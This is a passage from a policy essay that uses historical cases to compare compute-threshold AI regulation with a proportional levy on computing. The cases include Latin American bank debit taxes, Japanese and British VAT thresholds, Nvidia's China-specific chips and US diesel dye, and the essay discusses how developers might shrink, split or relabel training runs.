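Coelho studied both taxes and found that trading in these fully electronic markets responded far more strongly to a transaction cost than trading on the old exchange floors had. The estimates of 1 to 1.7 that Campbell and Froot relied on come from the earlier period. Electronic trading costs so little that even a 0.2% tax can be several times the other costs of a trade, so a rate that investors tolerated in 1986 may now drive many of them away.

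Both taxes also exclude most trading within a day, because they apply only to an investor's net purchases at the end of the day. Someone who buys a thousand shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon owes no tax.

### Taxes on bank accounts

Latin America has come closest to taxing all payments. Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela all taxed withdrawals from bank accounts at some point between the 1980s and 2005. Restrepo (2013), in *Bank Account Debit (BAD) Taxes, Bank Lending and Industrial Growth*, describes the usual base as cheques, electronic transfers, cash withdrawals, loan payments and most other payments out of an account. Government agencies, some non-profit organisations and, usually, payments between banks were exempt. Banks collected the tax, which made it cheap to run. Brazil and Ecuador also used the records to check income-tax returns.

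Ecuador went furthest, replacing its income tax with a 1% tax on financial transactions on 1 January 1999. LatinFinance's *A taxing situation* (1999) lists deposits, withdrawals, cheques and transfers to accounts abroad as taxed, and payments between banks and trades on the two stock exchanges as exempt. Cash machine withdrawals would also be exempt, according to Euromoney's *Ecuador*. In March, the government restored the income tax and kept the transaction tax as well, according to Martin's *Ecuador Increased Taxes* (1999).

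The tax raised 3.5% of GDP in 1999, more than any other tax of its kind in Restrepo's data. The UN's *Economic Survey of Latin America and the Caribbean 1999-2000* says that the tax led people to move money out of the banks. Together with the damage from El Niño and the loss of foreign credit, this left many banks short of cash. The government also froze part of the country's deposits in 1999. People who expect a freeze have reason to withdraw their money even without a tax, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the tax from that of the freeze.

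### How revenue changed with the rate

Researchers from the OECD and the IMF were pessimistic about these taxes. In *The Rates and Revenue of Bank Transaction Taxes*, Baca-Campodónico, de Mello and Kirilenko (2006) studied six of the countries and found that revenue declined over time if the rate stayed the same. Governments that wanted steady revenue therefore had to keep raising the rate, and each increase eroded the base by more than it raised revenue. In *Bank Debit Taxes in Latin America*, Coelho, Perry and Ebrill (2001) were somewhat less pessimistic. They concluded that the taxes had raised money in the short term, probably at a significant cost to the economy, and that they might work better at modest rates. (This Coelho, of the IMF, is not the one who studied France and Italy.)

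Restrepo's yearly figures allow a rough check. Dividing revenue by the rate gives the size of the base, here as a multiple of GDP:

| Country and years | Rate | Revenue, % of GDP | Base, multiple of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 1998 to 2005 | 0.20% to 0.38% | 0.83 to 1.36 | 4.2 to 3.6 |
| Colombia, 1999 to 2005 | 0.20% to 0.40% | 0.49 to 0.71 | 2.5 to 1.8 |
| Venezuela, 2002 to 2003 | 0.76% to 0.88% | 1.56 to 1.35 | 2.1 to 1.5 |
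| Ecuador, 1999 to 2000 | 1.00% to 0.80% | 3.51 to 2.34 | 3.5 to 2.9 |
| Argentina, 2001 to 2004 | 0.60% throughout | 1.46 to 1.72 | 2.4 to 2.9 |

Venezuela and Ecuador fit the pessimistic view much better than Brazil and Colombia do. Venezuela raised its rate and collected less. Ecuador cut its rate by a fifth and lost a third of its revenue, because the base also kept shrinking. Brazil nearly doubled its rate and collected 64% more, and Colombia doubled its rate and collected 45% more. For each 10% increase in the rate, the base fell by about 2% in Brazil and 4% in Colombia. Argentina's revenue rose although its rate did not change.

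These comparisons are crude. Venezuela had a long general strike during the winter of 2002–03, Argentina was recovering from a financial collapse for part of the period, and the growth of banking may have hidden some of the erosion in Brazil. Argentina and Ecuador also taxed both incoming and outgoing money, so their bases are not comparable with the others'. Still, the figures suggest that a broad tax at a few tenths of a percent can keep most of its base for years, and that the base is more likely to erode at rates closer to 1%.

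They also bear on the dispute over Feige's universal tax on payments. Feige assumed a base about sixty times American GDP, but no country in the table had a base much above four times its own GDP. Feige's tax had to raise a sixth of GDP. A tax on Brazil's base would have needed a rate of more than 4.5% to raise that share, even if nobody had changed their behaviour. The United States has far larger financial markets than Brazil, but Brazil's base was much closer to Shvedov's base of ordinary payments than to Feige's base of all payments.

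### Cash

Using cash was the most obvious way to avoid these taxes. Restrepo compared the seven countries with Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay from 1986 to 2005, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected the whole region in a given year. At the average tax rate of 0.49%, the estimates imply that cash outside the banks rose by nearly $6 for every $100 of deposits. The average level over the period was $16. Deposits fell by about 6% of GDP, from an average of 28%. Bank lending to businesses and households also fell, by 6 to 10% of GDP, depending on which countries the comparison includes.

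Governments often taxed bank transactions in hard times, when people might have lost faith in banks anyway. Restrepo accounted for banking crises, inflation and economic growth, and found no sign that lending had begun to fall in the two years before a tax. That makes the tax a more likely cause of the fall in lending, though ten countries is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and a yes-or-no measure of banking crises can't fully capture how bad each one was. The published version, *The effects of taxing bank transactions on bank credit and industrial growth* (Restrepo, 2019), also finds that the taxes slowed economic growth.

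The move to cash is a problem for Feige's plan to tax cash whenever it left or entered a bank. Most of the Latin American taxes already applied to cash withdrawals, and people still switched, because a banknote can change hands many times before it returns to a bank. If someone pays a 0.4% tax to withdraw a note that is then used for four purchases, the tax comes to 0.1% per purchase, whereas four bank transfers of the same amount would each be taxed at 0.4%.

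People also endorsed the same cheque several times, so that one withdrawal settled a chain of debts. In Argentina, people paid with tax-exempt notes issued by provincial governments, and Colombian firms used their own transferable notes. *The Impact of Financial Transactions Taxes on Money Demand in Colombia* (Giraldo and Buckles, 2011) found signs that Colombians moved money from current accounts to savings accounts. Australians moved accounts abroad, which Restrepo describes as a central factor in Australia's abolition of a similar tax.

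Ghana's more recent tax applied only to electronic transfers, so people could avoid it simply by paying in cash. From May 2022, Ghana charged 1.5% on these transfers, including those by mobile phone, above a daily allowance of 100 cedis. It cut the rate to 1% in January 2023 and repealed the tax in 2025.

### The cost of leaving

The tax rate alone is a poor guide to how many people left the taxed market. Swedish bond traders left over a tax of 0.03% on buying and selling a long bond, while Britain kept a large tax base at 0.5% and Brazil kept one at 0.38%. The difference was whether people had a good alternative at a similar cost. A forward-rate agreement did almost the same job as a bond future for almost the same cost, so even a very small tax made switching worthwhile. A futures contract is a poor substitute for shares if someone wants to own part of a British company and vote at its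 meetings, and a large Brazilian firm can't easily replace bank payments with cash.

Governments had two ways to make a transaction tax harder to avoid. They could attach it to something that people couldn't replace or take elsewhere, as Britain did with the share register. Or they could charge people for moving out of the tax's reach, as Britain did with depositary receipts and Sweden did with money that its residents moved abroad. Neither method stopped people from paying less tax by making fewer transactions.

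When Colombia introduced its 0.2% tax on transactions in 1999, it charged payments between banks only 0.012%. In March the Constitutional Court struck down the lower rate, so even these payments, the most sensitive to the tax, were charged the full rate. If a loan is renewed every night and taxed once each time, the tax over 250 business days adds up to 3% of the loan at the lower rate and 50% at the higher one. Restrepo recounts that the market in loans between banks virtually disappeared, and in August the government exempted it.

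## Splitting: why a line invites it and a proportional tax does not

Transaction taxes gave people a reason to replace many payments with a few. A threshold has the opposite effect because it burdens only large activities, which gives people a reason to keep each one small. According to premise 2, a proportional levy removes that reason.

### Just above the threshold

Many tax systems charge a higher rate only on the part of a person's income above a certain level. Economists call this a kink. A threshold on training runs is a notch, because the one operation that takes a run over it brings the entire cost of complying with the law.

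Suppose computing costs $15 million per 10^25 FLOP, as it did for training in the earlier example, so a run of 10^26 costs $150 million. Suppose too that each doubling of training compute is worth the same amount to the developer. The developer will then add compute until the last dollar spent brings in only one dollar more. Near that point the last few operations are barely worth having, so giving them up costs little. If the planned run has size C and costs P, stopping at a threshold L means a loss of

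loss = P × ln(C / L) − P × (1 − L / C).

The first term is the value given up, and the second is the money saved on computing. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP the formula gives:

| Planned run, FLOP | Cost of the planned run | Loss from stopping at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $165 million | $0.7 million |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $180 million | $2.8 million |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $225 million | $16 million |
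| 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $58 million |

If compliance costs $3 million, every developer planning a run between 10^26 and about 1.2 × 10^26 does better by stopping at the threshold. Quadrupling that cost to $12 million only about doubles the range. So even light requirements can discourage runs slightly above the threshold, but a developer planning a run at twice the threshold will almost certainly comply.

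Splitting is much more expensive than shrinking. Suppose the company trains four specialist models of 3 × 10^25 operations each instead of one general model of 1.2 × 10^26, and each specialist handles a quarter of the tasks but is no better at them than a general model of its own size. The company still spends $180 million, but each task now gets a model two doublings smaller, which costs the company about $250 million in value. Specialising would have to recover nearly all of that loss before splitting beat training a slightly smaller general model.

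A shop can divide its sales between two companies and lose very little, but a model's capabilities depend on the compute used to train that one model. A training threshold is therefore more likely to make developers shrink their runs than split them.

### Only a proportional tax is neutral

Let T(x) be the tax on x units of computing. Splitting never pays if T(a) + T(b) is at least T(a + b) for all amounts a and b. Merging never pays if T(a) + T(b) is at most T(a + b). Both conditions hold only if

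T(a + b) = T(a) + T(b).

Setting a and b to zero gives T(0) = 2T(0), so T(0) = 0 and the tax can have no fixed fee. Applying the equation repeatedly gives T(nx) = nT(x) for any whole number n. If t is the tax on one unit, then n units owe tn. Now divide m units into n equal parts. The parts together owe T(m) = tm, so each owes

T(m/n) = t × (m/n).

This settles the tax for every fraction. Since fractions come as close as one likes to any other amount, a continuous tax, meaning one without jumps, must be T(x) = tx everywhere. (A tax that is never negative has to be continuous if it satisfies the equation, so in practice one need not assume it.)

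Premise 2 is therefore correct, and a proportional tax is the only continuous tax under which neither splitting nor merging changes the total owed. Splitting lowers the total if the rate rises with size, and merging lowers it if each taxpayer owes a fixed fee on top of a proportional tax. The cost of filing a return acts like a small fixed fee, so even a proportional tax would slightly favour merging.

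A proportional levy would still make runs smaller. In the example above, a 10% levy would shrink every planned run by about 9%, including runs far below today's thresholds. But no developer would have a special reason to stop at 10^26.

### An exemption brings splitting back

Governments like to spare small taxpayers, and some current bills to tax AI contain size exemptions. Suppose each company pays nothing on its first E units of computing and t on every unit after that. A company that uses X units owes t(X − E). If it divides into n companies that each use at least E, each gets its own exemption and together they owe t(X − nE). The saving is

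(n − 1) × t × E.

If some of the parts use less than E, they waste part of their exemptions and the saving is smaller.

Suppose the tax is $1.5 million per 10^25 FLOP, and each company's first 10^25 FLOP a year is exempt. A company that uses 10^27 FLOP in a year owes $148.5 million. Splitting into ten equal companies would reduce the total tax by $13.5 million, and splitting into a hundred would eliminate it.

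This exemption creates a kink, so hardly anyone would shrink just to stay under it. But it gives companies of every size a reason to split into subsidiaries, which they can do through paperwork alone. The subsidiaries could still rent time on the same chips and even share the work on one large model.

A small enough exemption would not give firms a reason to split. If it covers $1,000 of computing a year and the tax is 1%, each extra company a firm sets up saves it $10 a year, which is less than the company costs to run. An exemption for the first $100 million would save the firm $1 million a year per extra company.

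### Japan's divided companies

Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in April 1989. A company normally owes this tax on its sales, minus the tax it has already paid on its purchases. To spare small companies the paperwork, Japan let those with annual sales below 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) assume that their purchases were 80% of their sales, so they owed 0.6% of sales. Companies whose purchases were less than 80% of sales gained from the rule. A company with purchases at 65% of sales, and sales just under the threshold, saved about 2.3 million yen ($15,000) a year and lost all of that saving if its sales passed the threshold.

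Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared company sizes before and after the tax and found a cluster just below the threshold of 500 million yen. The 2006 draft examines about 14,800 companies a year, all of them in corporate groups. From 1988 to 1990, the concentration of companies at the threshold rose by 12%, and changes in their industry, age and workforce explained almost none of the increase. Companies with sales between 560 million and 1,080 million yen became rarer, and most of these could get under the threshold by dividing in two. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when Japan no longer had a threshold at that level, showed no such shift.

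In that draft, Onji estimates that the tax accounts for 10.7 to 12.7% of the new companies in these groups between July 1988 and March 1991. Savings of $10,000 to $25,000 a year were enough to prompt a split, at least in the smaller groups. The trucking group S-Line founded a subsidiary in November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house. The new company had the same address, telephone number and representative as another member of the group, and their combined sales were 529 million yen.

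Companies in the industries with the most to gain might have been expected to respond more strongly than others, but they did not, perhaps because they were harder to divide. The sample consists of groups, which can divide more easily than independent companies, so splitting may have been less common in the economy as a whole than in the sample. Splitting cost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990, only 3.4% of the total cost of favourable treatment for small businesses. Most of the rest went to companies that were small anyway.

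### British companies that stop growing

In Britain, a company must register for value-added tax once its turnover passes a threshold, which rose from £58,000 to £81,000 between 2004 and 2014. In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues used the tax records of almost a million companies from those years and found a surplus just below the threshold. The surplus was about 1.4 times the number of companies one would expect in a £1,000 band of turnover.

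That surplus is fairly modest, partly because 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered anyway. A company that sells mainly to other businesses loses little by charging the tax, because its customers can reclaim it, and registration lets the company reclaim the tax on its own purchases. AI developers may also differ in how much they mind regulation. A developer whose customers already ask for safety tests has less reason to avoid a law that requires them.

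A later study, *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 2024), found that annual growth in turnover slows by up to two percentage points near the threshold, from an average of seven percent. Growth in costs also slows, which suggests that companies do less business rather than just report less. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Is the VAT threshold in the UK too high?* adds that growth does not slow in companies that registered by choice, while in the others it slows by three to four points.

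The British studies show companies shrinking, but they don't measure splitting. The first study excludes companies that belong to a larger VAT group, where splitting would be easiest to find.

Finland's much lower threshold may be the closest parallel to the AI thresholds. Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that Finnish companies stayed below it mainly to avoid the cost of compliance. The AI thresholds also impose paperwork and other obligations but hardly any tax.

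### Chips built to fit the limit

The closest case in computing is the US limits on exporting AI chips to China. The October 2022 rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). It applied only if they also had a processing score of at least 4,800, which combines the number of operations a chip can do per second with the length of the numbers it handles.

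Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. For Chinese customers, Nvidia introduced the A800, which had the same architecture but exchanged data at only 400 (CRN, *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*). It made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way, by slowing communication between chips (Tom's Hardware, *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*, 2023). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of the two chips were shipped to China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that all this was legal and reports that US officials thought such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

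A year later the government dropped the data-transfer test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the strictest category covered any chip that scored 4,800 or more. It also covered data-centre chips that scored as little as 1,600 if their performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. The A100's density is 6.04, according to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023). The new rule also covered the A800 and H800, and the government applied it to them within a week, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

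Officials added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips into something as powerful as a few restricted ones. Cutting a chip in half halves both its score and its area, so its density stays the same, just as splitting a run leaves the rate of a proportional tax unchanged. But the rule still has a threshold, because the density test does not apply to chips that score below 1,600.

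Nvidia then designed products to fit the new limit. Its RTX 4090 gaming graphics card exceeded the limit of 4,800 by about 10%, according to Jon Peddie Research. Overclock3D's *Nvidia launches their RTX 4090D graphics card and confirms it specifications* lists the Chinese version, the RTX 4090D, with 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384 and a power draw 25 watts lower. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports that the next Chinese version, the RTX 5090D, scores 4,750 and has nearly the same specifications as the RTX 5090 apart from a 29% cut in AI performance.

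| Chip for China | Limit | Original chip | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | below 600 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| RTX 4090D | score below 4,800 | about 5,280 | about 4,700, if the score falls in line with the cores |
| RTX 5090D | score below 4,800 | about 6,700, from the 29% cut | 4,750 |

The last two chips come within about 2% of the limit, so a company that knows exactly where a limit lies can design very close to it. AI developers may have less reason to do the same. Nvidia could recover the cost of a redesign over many thousands of chips, and exceeding the limit meant losing sales in a huge market. A developer that exceeds a training threshold has to write reports and run tests, but can still sell its model. (The United States has since relaxed its policy. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule under which officials can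 license chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case.)

### Do AI models gather below the thresholds?

If developers were shrinking their runs to stay under a threshold, one would expect unusually many models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and unusually few just above. Published figures can't show whether this is happening.

There are too few models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. By comparison, Liu and colleagues had 3.4 million annual company records. Estimates of training compute are also too rough. An estimate has to be accurate to within about 5% to distinguish a run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP from one of 1.05 × 10^26, and developers often publish too little for that. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Data on AI Models* that its coverage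 depends on what companies and researchers make public.

The way researchers find models could even create a false pattern. To find models from lesser-known developers that were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for test scores at least as good as those of models known to have passed that level. This search is more likely to turn up a model just above the threshold than one just below it. Epoch AI also warns that models further from the frontier are less likely to be in the data.

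The projected growth suggests that the thresholds are not holding back the leading developers, which is consistent with the table of losses for runs well above 10^26. Any clustering below the threshold would more likely involve companies reaching it for the first time, and might last only one generation of models. California and New York won't learn much about this clustering from their own records, because developers below the threshold don't have to report their runs.

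### Training at several sites

A developer can also train a single model on chips in several places. This does not avoid the European, Californian or New York threshold, because all three depend on the total computation used for a model. It would help the developer avoid a rule based on the size of data centres, or a levy that exempted a fixed amount of computing at each site.

In ordinary training, thousands of chips combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Large companies can provide these between their own data centres, and Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. Researchers have also found ways to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. The copies diverge during those steps,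 which wastes some of the computing.

Public training runs over ordinary internet connections are still fairly small. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates from a model that reaching 10^25 FLOP over slow connections costs about three times as much as doing so at a single site. Few developers would pay that much more to avoid paperwork. If the tax were a percentage of the price of computing, splitting the run this way would triple the tax too.

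### Adding the parts together

A government can counter splitting by adding the parts together and comparing the total with the threshold. CSET explains two ways the US chip rules do this. A manufacturer can't get under the threshold by putting several weaker chips on one circuit board, because the score covers the whole board. An exporter must also consider where a buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rules just by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary.

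To add parts together, officials need to know who controls each part and which ones belong together. Japan's rule for this was easy to avoid. Onji explains that the tax office would treat a new company as part of its parent only if the founders had paid for its shares with assets instead of cash and related parties held most of those shares. Even then, a subsidiary in a different industry from its parent counted as separate in later years. S-Line's two companies shared a telephone number, but each apparently kept its own right to the simplified scheme.

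An AI regulator would need records of runs below the threshold, including those of subsidiaries and partners, and would have to choose a period over which to add them up. It would also have to decide which models to count together. Four specialist models that work as one product might reasonably count as a single model, but four unrelated models of the same size pose a different risk from one large one. Adding up unrelated models would impose the duties on companies that had never trained a particularly capable model.

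A flat tax without an exemption requires none of these decisions, because the total tax is the same however a company divides its computing. With an exemption, tax collectors would need much the same information about ownership as the regulator. That information would not help either of them stop a developer from shrinking a run to stay under the line, because a developer that ends its only run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP has no other parts to add to it.

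## Relabelling: does it matter what the computation is for?

A developer that won't shrink or split a large run may still be able to keep its total below a threshold by labelling some of the training as something else. The total includes only computing that the law treats as training, and the chips do the same arithmetic whatever the developer calls it. According to premise 3, a levy on every use of computing makes it unnecessary to distinguish training from other uses.

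### What a developer has to count

Developers train a large model in several stages. In pre-training, it learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, selected set, for example to make it follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data for training, run experiments that often fail, and test the finished model.

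Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, counts any computing meant to improve a model's capabilities before release. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10 should count the computing for all 100. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. California's much shorter rule, in the text of SB 53 on AGORA, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

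| Computing | Counts in the EU? | Counts in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No | Not mentioned |
| Training an older model that teaches the new one | No | Not mentioned |
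| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model | No | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | No | No |

These rules prevent the crudest relabelling. A laboratory that records the last month of a training run as "testing" is making a false report in Europe, because any computing that directly changes the model's parameters counts. Experiments are easier to exclude. A developer can train a large trial model, learn from it which data work best, discard it, and train the final model with less computing. The trial run doesn't count, although it improves the final model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

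The Commission also accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is almost 1.29 × 10^25, well above the threshold. It can't use this margin to report a figure it knows is too low, but it has little reason to measure more precisely.

### New models and modified ones

A provider can't restart the count of training computation in Europe by renaming a model. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, including after release, as work on the same model.

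Under the Commission's rule, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

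Whether anyone owes the systemic-risk duties can depend on which company does the later training. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2.5 × 10^24. Its total is then 1.15 × 10^25, so it must notify the Commission. If company B instead takes A's model and adds the same 2.5 × 10^24 on its own account, B has used 28% of the original compute and normally doesn't become a provider, while A's total stays at 9 × 10^24. The finished model is the same, but nobody owes the duties unless the Commission designates it. A model could reach almost 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP this way.

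The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. California's law seems to leave a similar gap, because it defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the developer has used or intends to use. A company that makes modest changes to somebody else's model therefore probably falls outside the law.

### Four gaps in the thresholds

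Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, described four ways a developer could produce a more capable model without crossing a training threshold. They wrote while President Biden's executive order was still in force, and some of the gaps have since narrowed.

The first gap they identify is fine-tuning. The executive order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold, then kept training it and called the rest fine-tuning. This relabelling saves no computing. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They calculated that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement researchers can reliably detect. By the same formula, the extra third that the Commission allows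 other companies would reduce the error by about 4%.

They wanted to ignore smaller amounts because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and far too many people do it for regulators to track. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But they also cited a method that greatly improved performance with only 0.1 to 1% of the original compute, so a small amount of fine-tuning isn't always harmless. Europe and California now count all of a developer's own fine-tuning.

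The second gap is the reuse of existing models. One form of reuse is distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an older "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. For distillation, they base this figure largely on students about a tenth the size of their teachers. A fairer comparison is with a model trained from scratch to the same level as the student, which gives a saving of at most 60%, or a factor of 2.5, in the results they show. The other evidence for a tenfold saving comes from two reinforcement learning techniques in which a new system learns from one that has already mastered the task. In one experiment, the student needed 9.58 times fewer steps than a system trained from scratch to reach the same performance.

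Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the computing a teacher model uses to write private training data, but not the computing that trained the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this omission the "distillation loophole". Pistillo and Villalobos consider a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, keeps it private and sells only the student. In California, the developer would still be covered, because its duties begin with training a frontier model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the student. In Europe, the developer might be covered too. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it provides to others, and producing a student's training data could qualify.

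The third gap is model expansion, which means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. The larger model learns faster because part of it already works. In studies, this saved 20 to 76% of training compute, depending on the technique. Many of these studies used small models, such as BERT and GPT-2, so the savings may not hold for the largest ones. If a 50% saving were possible at that scale, a developer could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25.

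The developer in that example has found a way to train with less computing. This is not relabelling, because the developer would stay under the threshold even if regulators counted every operation. A tax on computing would not prevent this either, since a developer that halves its computing also halves its tax. That is the correct result for such a tax, but if the purpose is to identify capable models, the tax has the same weakness as the threshold.

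### Extra inference

The fourth gap is inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can make up for a 100-fold reduction in training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference on each request. The gains then level off for most tasks, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the usual inference can make up for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold reduction.

Avoiding a threshold this way takes more computing overall if the model has many users. By their rule, a model trained efficiently with 10^26 FLOP needs about 10^12 FLOP for each token it produces, and one trained with 10^24 needs about 10^11. Suppose a developer trains the smaller model and uses 100 to 1,000 times as much inference to match the larger one. The developer saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training, but then uses 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP to match each token that the larger model could produce with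 10^12. The extra inference uses up the saving after 1 to 11 trillion tokens. The switch therefore makes most sense for a model with few users, such as one that a laboratory keeps for its own hardest problems.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's total. But the conversion rate depends on the task, so regulators would have to know what people were asking the model to do. A tax that applies the same percentage to training and inference needs no conversion rate.

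Their paper came out soon after OpenAI's o1, an early model that relied on long reasoning at inference. By September 2026, Ansari was describing extra inference as a major source of capability, sometimes at a cost comparable to a small training run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that a deployed model's abilities also depend heavily on its tools, such as web search and coding environments. Tools can add a lot of capability with little computing, so neither a threshold nor a levy would capture much of their effect.

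Reinforcement learning has made it harder to separate training from inference. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training, whereas older fine-tuning typically used 1% as much compute. Much of this work consists of generating attempts at problems, which requires the same calculations from the chips as answering a user. California counts this compute towards its training threshold because SB 53 names reinforcement learning. In Europe, the rule on discarded samples suggests that failed attempts count as well.

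A company can use the same computation for both purposes. Suppose it answers a billion questions from customers, and later trains its next model on the best million answers. Read literally, the Commission's rule on private synthetic data would add the computing for all billion answers to the new model's total, including those it didn't train on. The company would argue that it produced the answers for customers, so none of that computing should count. Under a levy, the company would pay for the computing when it produced each answer, and nobody would need to decide whether the answer was also training data.

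### Untaxed heating oil in diesel engines

The closest tax parallel is diesel. The United States taxes diesel for road vehicles but not heating oil. The two fuels are almost the same, so a dealer could buy untaxed heating oil and sell it to truckers as taxed diesel. Inspectors had to follow the fuel through a chain of sales records to catch this.

In October 1993, the federal government began requiring suppliers to add red dye to untaxed fuel before distributing it. An inspector could then catch an evader by looking in a truck's tank. *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (Marion and Muehlegger, 2008) compared sales of diesel and heating oil in each state before and after the change. Diesel sales rose 26%, and heating oil sales fell by a similar amount. If truckers burned as much fuel as before, about a fifth of their fuel had previously escaped the tax.

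The federal diesel tax also rose by 4.3 cents a gallon that month, which should have reduced taxed sales, so it can't explain the increase. New limits on sulphur in road diesel took effect at the same time and may have made heating oil harder to pass off as diesel. But the increase in diesel sales was larger in states with higher fuel taxes, as one would expect if people had been evading the tax.

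The government could also have ended the fraud by taxing heating oil at the same rate as road fuel. That would have made the dye unnecessary, but households would have paid road tax to heat their homes. A levy on all computing involves the same trade-off. It makes relabelling pointless, but it also taxes uses that nobody particularly wanted to tax.

A regulator that needs to distinguish between kinds of computing may eventually have something like the dye. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy in distinguishing training, inference and non-AI computing by measuring a single chip's power use. It also reports that disguising training as inference slowed the training by 28 to 69%. Such measurements could help to enforce a training threshold, but they could not show whether the customer was a student, a bank or a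 hospital.

### The labels that remain

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on pre-training, $30 million on synthetic data, $40 million on failed experiments, $10 million on tests and $120 million on answering users. A 1% levy comes to $3 million, however the laboratory divides the $300 million among these categories. The levy is also the same whether the laboratory trains a new model or modifies an old one, even if somebody else developed the original.

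Premise 3 therefore holds for a tax with no exemptions. Each exemption would again make the tax owed depend on how the computation is labelled, which would give taxpayers a reason to mislabel it.

If the government taxed only AI, it would have to define AI. Even a narrower definition takes considerable judgement. Under the Commission's guidelines, a language model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text is probably general-purpose, but a model trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather is not. The Commission can examine borderline models one at a time, but a tax collector would have to classify every job in every data centre, including jobs that mix AI with ordinary software. Faivre and Cen worried about one such case, a search engine that indirectly supplies training data.

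Governments may also want to exempt computing that businesses use to make other things, since taxing it can make the tax cascade, with later sales taxed on prices that already include it. It is easier to check whether a customer is a business than what its chips are doing, and many sales taxes already treat business customers differently. But a self-employed translator may use the same AI subscription for work and for planning holidays. The larger problem for AI policy is that a commercial training run is itself a business input, so a full exemption for business use would remove every such run from the tax while people still paid it on their personal chatbots.

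An exemption for research would be even harder to limit, because almost any training run at a leading laboratory could plausibly qualify. The AI Act already excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This works for a rule about products, because the exclusion ends when the company releases the model. But a tax collector has to decide whether a run is exempt while the chips are running, when the company may not know whether an experiment will become a product.

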